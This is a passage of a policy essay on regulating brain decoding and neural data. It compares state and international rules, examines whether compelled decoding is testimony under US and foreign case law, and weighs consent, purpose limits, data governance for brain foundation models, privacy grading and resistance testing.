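| Rule | Recording | Inference | Training reuse | Decoding by the state | Rests on consent alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | Yes | Yes | Needs specific consent | In principle | No |
| UNESCO (not binding) | Yes | Yes, even from non-neural data | Needs opt-in or a legal basis | Opposes arbitrary or unlawful surveillance | No |
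| Colorado | If used for identification | Same limit | Needs consent | No | Largely |
| California | Yes | If drawn from neural data | Consumer can limit it | No | No, mainly an opt-out |
| Montana | Yes | Unclear | Needs separate consent | No | Largely |
| Connecticut | Central nervous system only | Partly | Needs consent and necessity | No | No |
| Vermont | Right without a definition | Unclear | Unclear | Possibly | No |
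| Delaware (from 2027) | Yes | If it reveals a sensitive category | Needs consent and necessity | No | No |
| EU | If linked to a person | Yes | Limited, with a research exception | Regulated, not banned | No |
| China | Probably | Probably | Needs consent or another legal basis | Allowed for legal duties | No |

### Testimony or physical evidence

Many legal systems protect people from having to testify against themselves but let the police take blood or fingerprints by force. Brain decoding fits neither category well. The electrodes measure a bodily process, as a blood test does, but the result may be something the person knows and doesn't want to tell.

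The US Supreme Court has never ruled on compelled brain recording, and its older decisions offer support for both sides. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), it allowed police to have a doctor take a driver's blood against his will. The court added that lie detection might be different, because using bodily responses, "whether willed or not", to determine guilt goes against the spirit of the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination. That remark supports treating decoded thoughts as testimony, but it wasn't part of the ruling, so it doesn't bind later courts.

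In *Pennsylvania v. Muniz* (1990), police asked a man they suspected of drunk driving for the date of his sixth birthday, and he couldn't work it out. The court treated his reply as testimony, partly because the question had forced him to choose between telling the truth, lying and staying silent. A decoder that works without a person's cooperation gives them no such choice. If courts see that choice as essential to testimony, people will lose protection as decoders come to need less cooperation.

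Judges already disagree about whether suspects give testimony when police force them to unlock phones with their thumbs. In 2024 a federal appeals court in California held that they don't, because the act takes no mental effort. In January 2025 another, in Washington, D.C., held that they do, because unlocking a phone shows that the suspect controls it. An automatic brain response to a picture of a murder weapon would probably not be testimony under the first court's reasoning, but under the second's it would depend on what the response revealed. India's Supreme Court took a view close to the second when it banned forced brain tests.

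American courts let investigators compel a person to read a text aloud so that experts can compare the voice with a recording. The Supreme Court approved this in 1973 because the sample shows only the voice's physical properties. Prosecutors could argue that an hour of calibration scans, taken while a suspect watches a silent film, is the same kind of sample, since the suspect answers no questions and the police already know what is in the film. But film alignment would let them use the scans to decode other brain recordings of the same person. A court that considered the two steps separately might allow both.

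Stored recordings get even less protection. The Fifth Amendment generally doesn't cover the contents of records that a person created voluntarily, and a headset company can't claim the right on its customer's behalf. The police might need a warrant, since the Supreme Court has required one for historical phone location data, but a warrant only requires good reason to expect evidence. The European Court of Human Rights held in 1996 that the right against self-incrimination doesn't extend to material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as blood samples. An old EEG file fits that description, but a response that the police provoke by showing a picture fits it less well because it didn't exist beforehand.

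### Banning compelled decoding

A ban like the one Guterres recommends would make it unnecessary to decide whether brain activity is testimony. Its protection also would not depend on how accurate decoders become or how well people can resist them. Even an inaccurate decoder can do harm in a police station if people believe its output.

Deciding what counts as compulsion is difficult. A suspect in custody may volunteer for a test because refusing would look like guilt. Guterres therefore wants any consent in the justice system to be free, informed and revocable, with access to an independent lawyer of the suspect's choice. He wants courts to examine that consent under the highest standards of evidence, and recommends independent scientific review before a court admits any such evidence. That review would be useful for semantic decoders, which have regularly mixed up who did what to whom.

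Some would object that a ban that also covered voluntary tests could deprive innocent suspects of a defence. A brief from the Geneva Academy (2026) argues that neurotechnology could make legal proceedings more accurate and fairer if courts attend to its scientific validity and to constitutional safeguards. So far this is mostly a hope. If courts accepted brain tests as proof of innocence, suspects who refused them would also face more pressure.

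To work, a ban on forced decoding would also have to exclude other evidence that the decoding helps police find. India's rule lets courts admit such evidence when the test was voluntary, but allowing it after forced decoding would give investigators a reason to break the ban. The ban would also have to cover recordings that police buy or seize from companies, because police could use those without forcing the suspect to do anything.

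### Governing the data that trains decoders

Consent from the person being decoded doesn't protect the people whose recordings trained the decoder, or vice versa. Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*, examine the use of people's recordings for training. Developers combine public research and medical archives with recordings from commercial devices. Some of the archives are decades old, and the patients and volunteers in them agreed to much narrower uses than training these models.

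Companies are already using such models. Hanley and colleagues cite Piramidal, a start-up testing one in intensive care at the Cleveland Clinic, and Muse, which has put models into its EEG headbands. They also cite BrainWave, a model that needed only five labelled examples to detect early Alzheimer's disease. BrainWave may be an unusually good case, since other foundation models have gained much less from pretraining when labels were scarce. But its result shows how an archive without diagnoses could later yield medical information about the people in it.

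Hanley and colleagues doubt that the rules now emerging for text and images will suit brain data. Disputes over language models are often about copyright, but patients don't create EEG recordings the way authors write books. The researchers suggest thinking instead in terms of stewardship, dignity and collective governance. For example, a hospital could appoint a board that includes patients to decide which developers may train models on its recordings and for what purposes.

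A collective decision makes sense because individual refusals achieve little. A board that controlled all the recordings could refuse the whole project, or allow a seizure detector and forbid a language decoder. But it would have no power over a rival archive, and contributors might vote for a decoder that mainly harms other people.

Existing disclosure rules may not cover models trained on brain data. Connecticut now requires companies to disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models, but a model that learns to fill gaps in EEG isn't a language model. Vermont's general privacy law, which takes effect in 2028, also requires disclosure for AI training, according to Koley Jessen's *Vermont Becomes 24th State to Enact Comprehensive Consumer Privacy Law*. Disclosure would at least let customers and regulators know that the training has happened.

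Regulators have a stronger remedy when a company obtains data improperly: they can order it to delete the models it built from that data. In 2021 the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete users' pictures and the face recognition models it had built from them. The same kind of order could work against a headset company that had not released its model. It would do little about a model like TRIBE v2, whose weights anyone can download, so approval has to come before release.

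### Consent forms and limits on purpose

A consent form can describe an experiment accurately and still leave out what the scans could be used for, as with film alignment. A better form would list the important uses: decoding the person's other recordings, training models that decode other people, and publishing the recordings or the models. The person could then agree to or refuse each use separately.

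This takes researchers little effort for uses they already know about. It can't work for unknown uses, since nobody in 2010 could have described a decoder from 2026. Researchers could instead ask people again before a new kind of use, or let the consent expire after a fixed time. Both are hard with old archives, where participants may have moved or died. Guterres's requirement that consent be revocable has a similar limit, because people can withdraw their data from a hospital's database but can't remove copies from strangers' computers.

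Purpose limits restrict what whoever holds a recording can do with it. California's Senate Bill 44 would have required businesses to use neural data from a brain-computer interface only for the purpose for which they collected it, and to delete it once they had achieved that purpose, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Brain-computer interfaces* (2025). These rules would have directly addressed the risk that someone uses a better decoder on a recording made years earlier. The bill failed in February 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 44*.

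The bill, which did not pass, would have covered only devices that a person's brain can communicate with directly and control, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025). It might not have applied to a headband that only monitors sleep, because it isn't clear that the wearer's brain controls such a device.

The strength of purpose limits also depends on how broadly a company may describe its purpose. A stated purpose such as "to improve our services" could cover training almost any decoder. A useful law would treat a decoder for a new kind of content as a new purpose, even if the company runs it on the same file.

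Mandatory deletion hinders scientific research. Shirakawa and colleagues could expose spurious picture reconstructions only because the original scans were still available. *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from*, published in the neuroscience magazine *The Transmitter* in October 2026, favours laws based on use, so that basic researchers can keep sharing recordings. This approach suits decoding well because the same scan can help a patient or incriminate a suspect. But people cannot tell when someone runs a decoder on their stored scans, so a rule about use needs access controls and logs that an outsider can inspect.

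### Grading protection and publishing tests

Companies often say they protect brain data but don't explain against whom. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, propose grading protections at four levels of strength. They also classify each method by what it protects, such as the recording, the model or the output, and when, from collection to long-term reuse. They criticize earlier reviews for treating very different methods, such as encryption and differential privacy, as if they were comparable.

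Differential privacy is a good example of why the object of protection matters. It adds noise during training so that one person's data can't change the model much. For any possible result,

P(result with your data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without your data)

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.11, so including you makes any result at most 11% more likely. An outsider who studies the model can therefore learn little about your particular recording. But the guarantee says nothing about a stranger whom someone later decodes with the model. A decoder could earn an excellent grade for protecting its contributors and still read the brain activity of people who never contributed.

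Sun and colleagues also want systems to remove information that a task doesn't need. A program that recognises emotions shouldn't keep the user's identity, and one that controls a wheelchair shouldn't build a psychological profile. This rule is sound for wheelchairs but helps less with a semantic decoder, whose task is to recover the content that people want to keep private. A label on a headset should therefore state separately whether outsiders, the manufacturer and the police can decode the recording.

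Tests of decoders could follow the same principle. Zhang and colleagues propose ten items that every study of imagined pictures should report, with suggested criteria for passing. They applied the list to ten published studies, and none reported all ten in a form readers could fully check. The list covers only one kind of decoder, but journals could require something similar for every kind.

To show whether each new decoder needs the subject's cooperation, researchers would need to test it on people whose data wasn't used in training, first with no calibration, then with ten minutes and an hour of it. They should report each person's results as well as the average, because individual results can vary widely. Participants should also try to resist decoding using several methods, and the researchers should report what the decoder recovers of both the protected content and the distraction.

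Such tests need more people than the three in the 2023 study. If all *n* participants resist successfully, the highest failure rate that remains compatible with the result at the usual statistical standard is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is 63% for three people and about 10% for 30, and it takes 59 people to get below 5%. Even then, the result would apply only to that decoder and to people like the volunteers. Researchers would have to repeat the analysis when a better decoder appeared.

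Publishing recordings from resistance tests could help a developer build a decoder that overcomes resistance, since the developer would need examples of both failed and successful attempts. Laboratories could publish the scores and let other researchers apply for the recordings. Keeping the scores secret would be worse, because the public would keep relying on results from 2023 while anyone with a scanner could run the test privately.

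### The case against special rules

Some supporters of new rules want explicit "neurorights", such as rights to mental privacy and personal identity. *International Human Rights Protection Gaps in the Age of Neurotechnology* (Genser, Herrmann and Yuste, 2022) argues that existing human rights law leaves gaps. Critics such as the legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz reply that the law already protects privacy and freedom of thought, and that adding rights for each new technology weakens existing ones. A court could ban compelled decoding under freedom of thought without a new treaty. But people would have to wait for a suitable case, and until then the police would have no clear rule.

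A related objection is that neural data isn't special. Current decoders make many errors and fill gaps with guesses from language models and image generators, so they don't support the description of neural data in Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) as offering "direct and unfiltered insight" into a person's thoughts and feelings. A search history or a private message often reveals more than an hour of consumer EEG. If a company can infer the same mood from eye movements or typing, a law that covers only brain recordings just encourages it to use another sensor.

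Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, also considers laws about neural data insufficient, but he doesn't conclude that minds need no protection. One answer is to cover other data that reveal mental states, as UNESCO does. Another is Delaware's rule on inferences, though it covers only some of what a decoder could find. Both suit decoding better than California's definition, which leaves out inferences from non-neural sources. Still, one reason to give neural data special treatment is that people have much less control over what their brains reveal than over what they type, and they can't know what a future decoder will recover.

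The most serious objection to requiring new consent for every model is that it could slow work on decoders for patients who can't speak. These patients need decoders that work after little training, and building those means pooling recordings from many hospitals. Someone with severe aphasia may struggle with even one consent form. Small companies would also have to design implants around several definitions of neural data.

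This is a good argument against mandatory deletion and against treating every reuse as suspect. It does not count against a ban on compelled decoding, because no patient's speech device depends on interrogating prisoners. It also does not justify letting a manufacturer sell a user's recordings or decode them for advertisers. Lawmakers could let hospitals share data for medical devices through a process controlled by a board that includes patients, and forbid the hospitals to pass the data, or models built from it, to anyone who would use them on unwilling people.
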